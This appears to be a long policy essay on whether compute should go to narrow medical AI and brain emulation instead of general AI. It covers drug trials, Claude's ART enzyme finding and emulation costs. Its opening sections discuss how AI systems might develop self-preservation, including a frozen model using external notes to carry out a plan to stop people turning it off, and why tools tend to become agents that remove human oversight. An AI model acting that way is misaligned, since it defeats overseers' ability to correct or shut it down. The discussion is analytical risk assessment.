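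The argument is weak as a general rule, though. A bacterium has no model of itself, but it swims away from poison because ancestors that did so left more descendants. Training by trial and error could similarly produce self-protective behavior wherever staying in operation raises a system's score. A system with a single task may also model itself. For example, software that defends a computer network may have to model the machine it runs on if that machine is part of the network.

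Planning tools are the most worrying exception. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes a tool that has to find the best plan for reaching some goal with its controller's resources. The tool is one of those resources and may be better at the work than anyone else available, so the best plan may well be to let it act. To find that plan, the tool has to take account of its own abilities, which a protein predictor never has to do.

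*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* relies on a different safeguard: developers freeze a network's parameters when they release it, so it can't form new memories. The paper concludes that the network can't carry out a plan with several stages, including a plan to stop people turning it off, because it doesn't know which steps it has finished. But an agent can keep its memory outside the network by writing notes to a file and rereading them before each step, and this is enough for a frozen model to work through a long task.

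Aguirre calls the idea that AI can't have goals of its own "absolute nonsense". He argues that people rarely see such goals in popular chatbots because developers train them out, and that developers could just as easily train them in. If he is right, whether a system tries to preserve itself depends on how developers train it and what they let it do. A narrow purpose makes self-preservation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

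### Why tools turn into agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that even a very capable planner need not be an agent. Such a program calculates which action would best achieve some result, and its programmers can have it display the answer, as Google Maps does, rather than carry it out. People could then have the intelligence without the autonomy, and Aguirre's line would be fairly easy to maintain.

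The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will not want to stop at tools that only advise them. A driver wants directions only in order to arrive. Keeping a person involved also limits speed. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose staff account for half the time its decisions take can at most double its speed unless it removes them from the process.

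Human supervision can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among several programs' suggestions. Branwen writes that from around 2007, players increasingly won because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, and that people now do little more than prepare the openings.

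Branwen expects agents to be more intelligent as well. A system that can act can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. It can also decline to act, which makes it a tool, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. Branwen notes that this proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The argument about speed is weaker in medicine than in trading, because much of the delay is in the laboratory or the clinic. Suppose an agent can screen a set of genes in a day, while a biologist would need six weeks, and two years of laboratory work follow in either case. Replacing the biologist shortens the project by about 5%, from 110 weeks to about 104. A research institute would lose little by having a person make the decisions, unless it wanted to screen far more genes than its staff could review.

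Some people doubt that agency adds much intelligence. They think nearly all of a chatbot's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and that making it an agent takes only a small amount of additional software. If they are right, a policy that allows tools but forbids agents would be hard to enforce, because anyone who has the tool could easily add that software.

### The evidence from biology in 2026

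Specialised models remain very strong at prediction. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, reads up to a million letters of DNA at once and predicts what a change in them would do. IBM reported that it beat existing tools on 22 of 24 tests of such predictions. The tests didn't compare it with a chatbot, but the result gives no sign that narrow models have reached their limit.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the general-purpose model Claude, announced a finding that suggests the opposite. Its researchers had told Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours, narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20, and wrote reports on those 20. In the raw DNA of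 a virus that infects bacteria, one agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme's gene, a layout that resembles CRISPR, which began as a bacterial defence against viruses. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, humans only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments.

Biologists already knew of the enzyme. Anthropic claimed to have discovered the repeats and a partner gene beside them, and named the whole system ART. Its experiments showed that the repeats produce a series of short RNA molecules, but did not establish whether the enzyme is active or what the system does for the virus. Other scientists have yet to review the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary but suggested it might lead to a new way of editing genes.

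The search was also unreliable. Anthropic repeated it ten times with the same instructions, and no run found the repeats, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). Anthropic separately asked seven of its models to describe the system from the same DNA. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When Anthropic supplied the DNA in files and added analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, it never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. The model did worse with more options, which fits the condition in Branwen's proof, since it had apparently not learned when to avoid using its tools.

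In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported using a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside another family of enzymes. Since a general-purpose model and a specialised one led to comparable discoveries, it is hard to argue that either kind was essential.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had made its discovery independently. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than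 a year ago. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents located by themselves. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript to Claude, and fears that Anthropic trained later models on them. In the same article, Anthropic says that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them.

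Both accounts could be true, since Mestre's group may have been first and Claude may still have learned nothing from its drafts. The test with DNA in the prompt suggests that a capable model can find the repeats without help. A leaked draft would have mattered more in choosing which of several thousand candidates to examine closely. The ten failed searches are some evidence that Claude had not memorised the answer, though a few documents in a vast training set might leave only a faint trace. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and an outsider would need to examine the training data to settle the question.

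People apparently reached the finding without a swarm of agents, which matters more for the choice between narrow and general systems. They took years, and Mestre worked with Claude for the last three, so even the slower search involved a general-purpose model. ART is therefore decent evidence that such models speed up open-ended searches, but poor evidence that they find things specialists can't.

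Some new systems combine specialised and general models. BioReason-Pro, which appears in the Arc Institute's *Arc Research*, joins a language model to a specialised numerical description of proteins so that it can reason in words about what a protein does. If such hybrids become common, it will make little sense to ask whether the specialised or the general model is better, because scientists will use the two together as a single tool.

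### If general models become the better scientific tool

If general-purpose models do outperform narrow ones in biology, a rule that allowed only narrow systems would give up some of the medical progress the proposal is meant to deliver. The premise that people can get most of the gains without general AI would also be harder to defend. Aguirre's line avoids much of this loss because it allows supervised general-purpose models, but it would improve safety less than a narrow-only rule. The permitted models would need only different software around them to become agents, and their owners would have commercial reasons to add it.

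Redirection would also become harder to measure. A data centre that runs Claude for biologists in the morning and for advertisers in the afternoon uses the same chips and model for both. Banning a type of model could not redirect compute from the advertisers to the biologists, but a funder could pay for more computing time for the biologists. The partial version of the proposal can work this way without an exact definition of general AI.

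Under a conditional halt, governments could stop developers from training more capable models but let scientists keep using the present ones. That use would require modest compute. Claude's search used about 216 million tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for the search, around 1/140,000 of the number needed to train it. Claude's actual size may be very different, but even hundreds of such searches would probably use little compute compared with a new training run.

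Capabilities would still improve under such a halt. As Aguirre explains, developers can get more out of a finished model by giving it tools, linking several copies together or letting it work longer on each problem. Scientists would benefit from these improvements, but so would anyone trying to turn a permitted model into an autonomous one. Regulators would have to retest the complete system whenever its owner changed the software around the model, even if the model stayed the same.

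## What compute can do for medicine without general AI

The health benefit of extra compute depends on what slows medicine down. More chips will help researchers who are waiting for calculations to finish, but will do little for those waiting for patients, measurements or money.

### How a drug gets made

Developing a new drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Researchers begin by choosing a target, usually a protein that helps cause a disease and that a drug could block or activate. Software can quickly search genetic data for proteins that look unusual in patients, but researchers need experiments to show that a protein causes the disease rather than merely accompanying it. If they choose wrongly, they may not find out until years later, when the drug does nothing for patients.

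Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target, leaves most other proteins alone and lasts long enough in the body to work. Computation helps most at this step, because a program can score millions of molecules so that the laboratory has to make only the best few. Some programs learn from molecules that chemists have already tested. Others simulate the physics by calculating the forces on every atom, moving each atom slightly, and repeating. One step usually covers about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating a millisecond takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps. More chips let a firm simulate more molecules at once, but they speed up any one simulation much less, because each step can't start until the previous one finishes.

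Researchers test the best drug candidates on cells and animals, looking for toxic effects and signs that the drug works. Software can predict some toxic effects from data on compounds already known to be harmful, but it can't make cells and animals grow or fall ill faster.

Three phases of trials in people follow. The figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

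| Phase | People | Question | Duration | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe in larger numbers? | 1–4 years | About 25–30% |

These rates multiply to 6–7%, which is lower than other estimates. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives a success rate of about 10% for drugs that enter trials, and KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts the share that regulators approve at around 12%. Phase 3 explains most of the gap. Teslo gives an average pass rate of 57.8% for that phase, and multiplying it by the FDA's rates for the first two phases gives 13%, before regulators reject any drugs.

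Software can draft documents, choose hospitals and match patients to trials, but it can't make patients respond to a drug sooner. After the trials a regulator reviews the evidence, and then somebody has to manufacture the drug, pay for it and get it to the people who need it. Delivery can fail even for old, cheap remedies. Many people still die of malaria, although mosquito nets and preventive medicines exist.

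### What AlphaFold needed

AlphaFold is the best example of computation removing an obstacle in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what can bind to it. Measuring the shapes of a handful of proteins can take a doctoral student most of their twenties, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of them experimentally.

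DeepMind could do this because structural biologists had spent decades putting their measurements into a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, in a standard format. The company also knew exactly what the output should be, and biologists already had ways to check it. Training AlphaFold cost little because laboratories had already paid for the measurements.

Cancer researchers have no such archive. "Cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, and a treatment for any of them might be a small molecule, a vaccine or a living cell. The measurements are also harder to make. Reading what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at one moment and cannot show how it came to resist a drug. AlphaFold works on single molecules, and a fault in one molecule causes a few diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia, but not most cancers, heart disease or Alzheimer's. As Transformer points out, biologists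 with a perfect list of protein shapes would still be far from knowing why tumours spread.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the agency is expected to rule on in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physical simulation, and the industry has no agreed rule for how much of the work AI must do.

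Rentosertib has a clearer claim to being an AI-discovered drug. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says AI picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, describes a mid-stage trial in 71 patients that measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Patients improved, and those on higher doses improved more. That pattern suggests a real effect, but the groups were small because the 71 patients were split among several doses.

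In 2026 Insilico began a Phase 3 trial. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, the trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and compare how fast they lose lung capacity. It is randomised and double-blind, so chance decides who gets the drug and neither patients nor doctors know who did. The company expects the trial to run until the end of 2029. Testing a one-year treatment will therefore take about three years, presumably because the sites need time to find enough patients.

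Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, but Bilodeau notes that the drug never got beyond an early trial.

The overall success rate is uncertain. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of molecules from AI-focused biotech companies passed Phase 1, well above the industry average. Only 40% passed Phase 2, about the same as for other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer, more favourable comparison, in which 45% of drugs from such companies advance from Phase 2, against 29% across the industry.

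Both comparisons rest on few drugs. If the 45% came from 20 drugs, nine of which advanced, for example, then 20 ordinary drugs with a 29% pass rate would do at least that well about 9% of the time by luck. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials.

A strong Phase 1 record with an ordinary Phase 2 record would make sense, though. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe, which depends partly on its chemistry. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients, and a well-designed molecule aimed at the wrong protein will fail it.

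Some companies now simulate clinical trials. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, shared its forecasts for several large trials with Reuters in July 2026 and got five of the first six right, KSL reports. It correctly predicted that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would fail, but wrongly predicted that a Novartis heart drug would succeed. Coin flips would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so this record is too short to rely on. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) calls for testing the models that companies use to support approval against real patients' outcomes, not merely against other models. If simulations pass such tests, companies could avoid paying for trials of drugs that are likely to fail, and compute would directly raise the share of trials that succeed.

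### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose a drug takes ten years, four in discovery and six in testing and approval. If compute makes discovery ten times faster, the total is 4/10 + 6, or 6.4 years. Even if discovery were instant, the drug would still take six years. The same arithmetic underlies Branwen's point about staff who have to approve a machine's decisions, except that here the slow step involves patients.

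Doubling the share of candidates that pass trials produces twice as many drugs from the same trials, though each drug takes as long as before. A programme that starts enough candidates each year to yield ten approved drugs a year, beginning in year 10, would have produced 10(*t* − 10) drugs by year *t*. With faster discovery it would have produced 10(*t* − 6.4), and with a doubled pass rate 20(*t* − 10). The doubled pass rate overtakes faster discovery at *t* = 13.6. By year 20 the totals would be 100 for the original programme, 136 with faster discovery and 200 with the doubled pass rate.

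This assumes that faster discovery doesn't put more candidates into trials. If it did, approvals would rise, but trials would need more patients and more money than the roughly $140 billion the industry already spends on testing each year. Raising the share of candidates that pass would increase approvals without requiring more patients.

Discovery matters somewhat less with real durations than in the example. Going from a target to a candidate ready for animal safety tests usually takes three to four years, according to Singh. It took 18 months for rentosertib. The regulatory pipeline typically takes another seven to eight years, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The midpoints of these ranges add up to 11 years. Discovery at rentosertib's speed would cut the total to nine years, and discovery ten times faster than usual would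 cut it to about 7.9, a saving of 29%. If the whole process takes 15 years and the extra time is all in discovery, the same tenfold speedup would save 45%.

The available trial results don't settle whether AI could double the pass rate. Raising Phase 1 success from 70% to 85% would increase the number of drugs that get through by about a fifth. Adding the Phase 2 advantage that PYMNTS reports would bring the increase to nearly 90%, provided the drugs did no worse than usual in Phase 3, which nobody can check yet.

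### Javorsky's argument about cancer

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, says that intelligence was definitely not the bottleneck in the drug development she has seen. She argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) that complex biology, poor data and bad incentives hold cancer research back far more than a lack of intelligence does. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement against superintelligence, so the conclusion suits her employer. Her reasons are still worth considering because most of them concern how medicine works now.

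She writes that, by some estimates, medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat for decades. When her father developed cancer of the oesophagus, around 2011, the five-year survival rate was 20%, and fourteen years later it was 21.9%.

The evidence is uneven. A count of medical knowledge is a poor measure of how much of it is useful, and one of the deadliest cancers may not represent the rest. Javorsky also describes cancer mortality as largely flat, but Amodei writes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades. That decline is slow, but it lowers the death rate by about a third in 20 years.

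Javorsky's explanation is stronger than her statistics. Chess has complete rules, so a computer can learn it by playing against itself. Evolution produced the body without such rules, and she claims that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe even if graphics chips covered the Earth. Whatever the exact figure, biologists have to measure what they cannot calculate. Many of their measurements are bad, and a model trained on them learns the errors too. Hospitals designed electronic records for billing, up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and 97% of cures in mice fail in people.

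Financial incentives affect whether a new drug reaches patients. Researchers used AI to discover halicin, an antibiotic, and validated it in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Javorsky blames the market, because antibiotics make little money, a problem that a better algorithm would not solve.

She also criticises regulators for judging drugs by their average effect. A drug that works very well in 30% of patients may fail its trial. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16(*σ*/*δ*)² patients in each group, where *δ* is the drug's average benefit and *σ* measures how much patients vary. If the drug helps only 30% of patients, the average benefit falls to 0.3*δ*, and the trial needs about 11 times as many people (1/0.3²). If doctors could identify the responders beforehand, they would avoid nearly all of that increase. Software might well find what distinguishes responders, but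 only in data from patients who had taken the drug or something like it.

Javorsky wants funders to support existing AI tools for defined medical tasks, such as reading scans or predicting toxicity. *The Roadmap Forward*, the plan from her project AI vs Cancer, also proposes a national store of linked cancer data, long-term studies of healthy people, better laboratory models made from human tissue, and payments to drug makers that depend on lasting remission. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, agrees with much of her essay, especially its objection to the idea that technology alone will solve such problems.

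If she is right, people would give up less by not building general AI, because even a superintelligence would have to wait for tumours to grow and patients to enrol. But the argument applies equally to the proposal to send chips to medicine. Researchers using protein models would face the same delays, and might be less able than a superintelligence to find a way round them.

Money, unlike compute, can pay for measurements and trials. Javorsky compares the $7.2 billion budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main American funder of basic cancer research, with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on superintelligence in 2026. One percent of the four largest technology companies' planned spending, or $7.25 billion, would double the institute's budget.

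### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works for days or weeks without supervision, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would be general AI, close to superintelligence, rather than today's protein models running on more chips.

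He thinks sceptics go wrong by picturing AI as a tool for analysing data biologists already have. He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs people or laboratory robots in running them, and invents new ways to measure. Such a system could produce the missing data, which would answer part of Javorsky's argument. Someone who only wants to run existing medical software on more chips can't give that answer.

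Amodei's estimate rests on the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene editor CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, drives perhaps more than half of progress in biology. He thinks more talent would increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Many began as cheap projects that nobody expected much from.

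These observations suggest that clever people are scarce, but they also fit other explanations. Amodei himself says that promising work often waits years because other scientists won't support it. Even if a highly intelligent AI produced an unpopular idea, someone would still have to provide a laboratory to test it.

He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Because experiments take time and often depend on earlier ones, he doubts that even powerful AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year. He expects it to find ways around many of these limits over time.

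If an 11-year project includes 7.5 years of testing and review, making discovery instant would speed it up only about 1.5 times, far short of a tenfold acceleration. Amodei argues that many projects can run in parallel, so the number of discoveries can grow tenfold even if each one takes years. He also expects testing to get shorter, with some drugs needing about one year from start to finish.

His reason is that many trials are large because most drugs barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and that it takes a big study to distinguish this benefit from chance. The rule of thumb for trial size supports his argument, since a drug with twice the benefit needs a quarter of the patients. He also points out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. Javorsky's response to this common example is that COVID runs its course in two weeks, while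 chronic diseases take decades.

Teslo refines this objection by separating a trial's chance of success from the time it takes. She argues that improving the first doesn't automatically improve the second. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed. Yet drug makers have almost abandoned the field, and only two candidates are in late-stage development. Showing that a drug prevents fractures costs $500 million to $1 billion, because a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough of them break a bone.

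A trial of a much better drug would need fewer participants, but the company would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group. The trial also has to be large enough to detect rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, it has to give the drug to about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

The most useful remedy may be a measurement that predicts the outcome early, such as bone density in place of fractures. The FDA accepts short-term measures in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and a 2015 study found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers than in solid tumours. AI could help find such measures, but Teslo says the bone-density effort took 12 years because of scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process. Researchers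 also need results from human trials to prove that an early measure predicts the later outcome.

Amodei and his critics agree on this point more than their predictions suggest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks regulators to prepare for early measures of this kind, simulated toxicity tests, and comparison groups assembled from existing data. He warns that without reform, AI would simply overload the system. Teslo wants early human trials to start more easily, as they do in Australia, where an ethics committee's approval is usually enough and sites can begin about twice as fast as in the United States.

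Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on his essay objected that AI would not stop at the level of the best humans, and one doubted that anybody could be confident there is no way around his limits. Another thought humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. But Jacob Kimmel, who runs a biotech company, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology research, which requires many small decisions based on faint signals. Nobody can rule out a superintelligence that overcomes all these obstacles, but a forecast that relies on one gives little idea of when the cures would arrive.

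The performance of current AI systems doesn't settle the dispute. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of the drug maker Eli Lilly judged AI "not particularly good" at problems in biology or chemistry. If he is right, the models themselves were lacking, and better ones might help more than Javorsky expects. Eli Lilly also signed a deal with Insilico that year. Amodei has since conceded that the industry hasn't delivered on its "big promises to benefit the world".

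### Where medicine is short of compute

More chips would help most where researchers already have good data and can check an answer quickly. Physical simulation of drug molecules fits that description, as does training large models on DNA. The shortage of chips is likely to be worst in universities.

| Medical use | What is scarce | What more chips would do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating how molecules bind | Compute, then laboratory time to check the results | Let researchers screen more candidates |
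| Training large biological models | Compute in universities; varied, reliable data everywhere | Help considerably where the data exist |
| Predicting ordinary protein shapes | Little | Add little, since the training was cheap |
| Finding the causes of cancer or Alzheimer's | Measurements in living people over time | Help analyse new data once someone collects it |
| Predicting trial results | Records of how patients responded | Help if the predictions prove reliable |
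| Running trials | Patients, years and money | Save some paperwork and recruitment time |
| Supplying antibiotics and malaria prevention | Buyers and health workers | Almost nothing |

Medicine could use only a small part of the compute now going to general AI. Investors put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, according to a McKinsey report that KSL cites, and much of that presumably paid for staff and laboratories. The sum is a little over 1% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. McKinsey also found that the money goes mainly to tasks such as designing molecules, where the technology already works best, rather than to the trials that slow the industry down.

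The partial version of the proposal therefore suits medicine better than a ban does, at least as a way to use chips. A grant of computing time to universities could produce results quickly, but medicine would have little use for the second or third hundred billion dollars' worth of hardware. Cash would achieve more, since at Teslo's prices $7.25 billion would pay for at least seven large osteoporosis trials, more than the number of drugs now waiting for one.

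## Whole-brain emulation as an alternative goal

Whole-brain emulation is the other main use that supporters of redirection propose for compute. Nobody has yet fully emulated even a worm. The case for giving it compute depends on how much work remains, how much extra chips would speed it up, and what people would do with the emulations.

### How to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap whose definitions the field still uses, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it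 would probably invent a memory. An emulation would recall the event if the copied brain held the memory, and otherwise would report that it had none.

Making an emulation takes a scan, which records one brain's wiring, and a functional model. To make the scan, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the pictures, traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the points where it passes signals to other neurons. This produces a wiring diagram called a connectome. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue to as much as 20 times its normal size, so that an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, while electron microscopes show shapes but very little chemistry.

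The functional model contains the rules by which the cells compute. A connectome shows that one neuron connects to another, but not how readily the second neuron will fire, how soon it can fire again, or how experience will change the connection. Modellers write equations for these properties and adjust their parameters until the digital neurons behave like real ones recorded in living tissue. A computer would need these rules to run any brain, and would also need a scan to run a particular person's brain.

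Scientists know the rules for a neuron's fast responses much better than the rules for its slower changes. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and laboratories have tested the equations for this for decades. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks. These changes are hard to measure because the methods that show a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so they can't show the same synapse before and after a change. Most brain models leave out lasting change, so they can respond to a taste or a sight but can't learn from it. The criteria for a "minimal brain emulation" on the website of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) don't include learning either. An emulated person who met only those criteria might never form a lasting memory.

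Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the builders of an emulation would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to understand how the brain thinks. Similarly, a programmer can run an old game on an emulated console without knowing how the game works.

### How much compute one brain would need

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, and the size of the project depends enormously on this. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating one human brain at normal speed, converted into the number of chips needed if each does 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the top speed of a recent AI chip.

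| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Signals of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Electrical state of each small segment of a neuron | 10²² | 10 million |
| Small molecules inside each segment | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 100 billion |

The figure in the third row is based on 10¹⁵ segments, each needing 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps per second. The figure in the second row is rougher. It is based on 10¹⁵ connections and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 10¹⁸ only if each connection needs one operation per step. The roadmap lists ten, so the figure should perhaps be 10¹⁹.

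At $30,000 per chip, a thousand chips would cost $30 million, which a university could raise. Ten million would cost $300 billion, a bit over 40% of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Ten billion would cost $300 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. If emulation requires modelling the molecules in the fourth row, and nobody finds a shortcut for calculating their effects, even redirecting all of today's chips would not provide nearly enough computing power to emulate a human brain.

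The 2025 estimate is nearer to the low end. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Memory is now a tighter limit than speed. The largest chips they consider hold 288 gigabytes, so three petabytes would fill more than 10,000 of them. Brain models can make little use of the circuits for multiplying grids of numbers that give AI chips their top speed. Without those circuits, Nvidia's widely used H100 chip performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, which raises the number of chips needed in the second row from a thousand to 15,000.

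### What researchers have emulated so far

Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of simulated time took about ten hours. The researchers had nearly enough hardware, but almost none of the data they needed to copy a real person's brain. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, though MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number.

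Researchers don't have enough data to emulate even the smallest brains. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its first connectome in 1986. Current models of it can crawl and react to their surroundings in a simulated body, but none behaves like a complete worm. One reason is that nobody has recorded more than about half of the neurons at once. A crawling worm twists its body and swings its head too fast for any existing program to track every cell.

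The most successful emulation so far is of the fruit fly. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have now completed connectomes for two adults. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from one of these connectomes, sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, and let the activity spread along the mapped connections. The pattern matched recordings from living flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced part of the circuit for grooming. But the group had silenced most of the simulated brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, court a mate or learn.

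A consortium has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same fish's brain. Having both kinds of data from one animal is rare, and it lets modellers test whether a model built from the wiring predicts the activity. Schons writes that the full connectome should be ready in 2026. The work has cost over $10 million since 2019.

Work on mammals is far behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest fully traced piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, with around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest piece of human brain is about the same size, and people have completely checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Most of the report's authors work in or near the field, and one owns shares in a company trying to build emulations, so they have some reason to be optimistic.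 Yet they rated existing models on ten properties and found none that scored highly on all of them.

### Which steps more chips would shorten

Tracing neurons is the step where compute has helped most. Software sometimes mistakenly splits one neuron into several or merges two into one, and people have to find the errors. In the cubic millimetre of human brain, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or the full-time work of 150 million people for a year. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognise what a real one looks like and reject implausible joins. It cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would bring the total down to nearly four billion hours. That would still occupy almost two million people for a year, but better software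 could take over the remaining work completely.

More chips would also help researchers run large models and fit their parameters. They might replace some experiments, because a computer can simulate the molecules at a synapse and predict how the synapse will change. By one rough estimate, such a simulation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as measuring a real neuron in a dish, so chips would have to become much cheaper or the methods much better.

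The rest of the work is physical. Finishing a human connectome in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy could be faster, but technicians would have to cut the brain into more than a million small blocks and swell and stain each one over several days. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Recording the living brain is the hardest part, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers may never be able to record every neuron in a human brain. They propose first learning how structure determines function in flies and fish, where scientists can measure both. Researchers would then infer the activity of larger brains from their wiring and chemistry, though nobody has shown that this works for a mammal.

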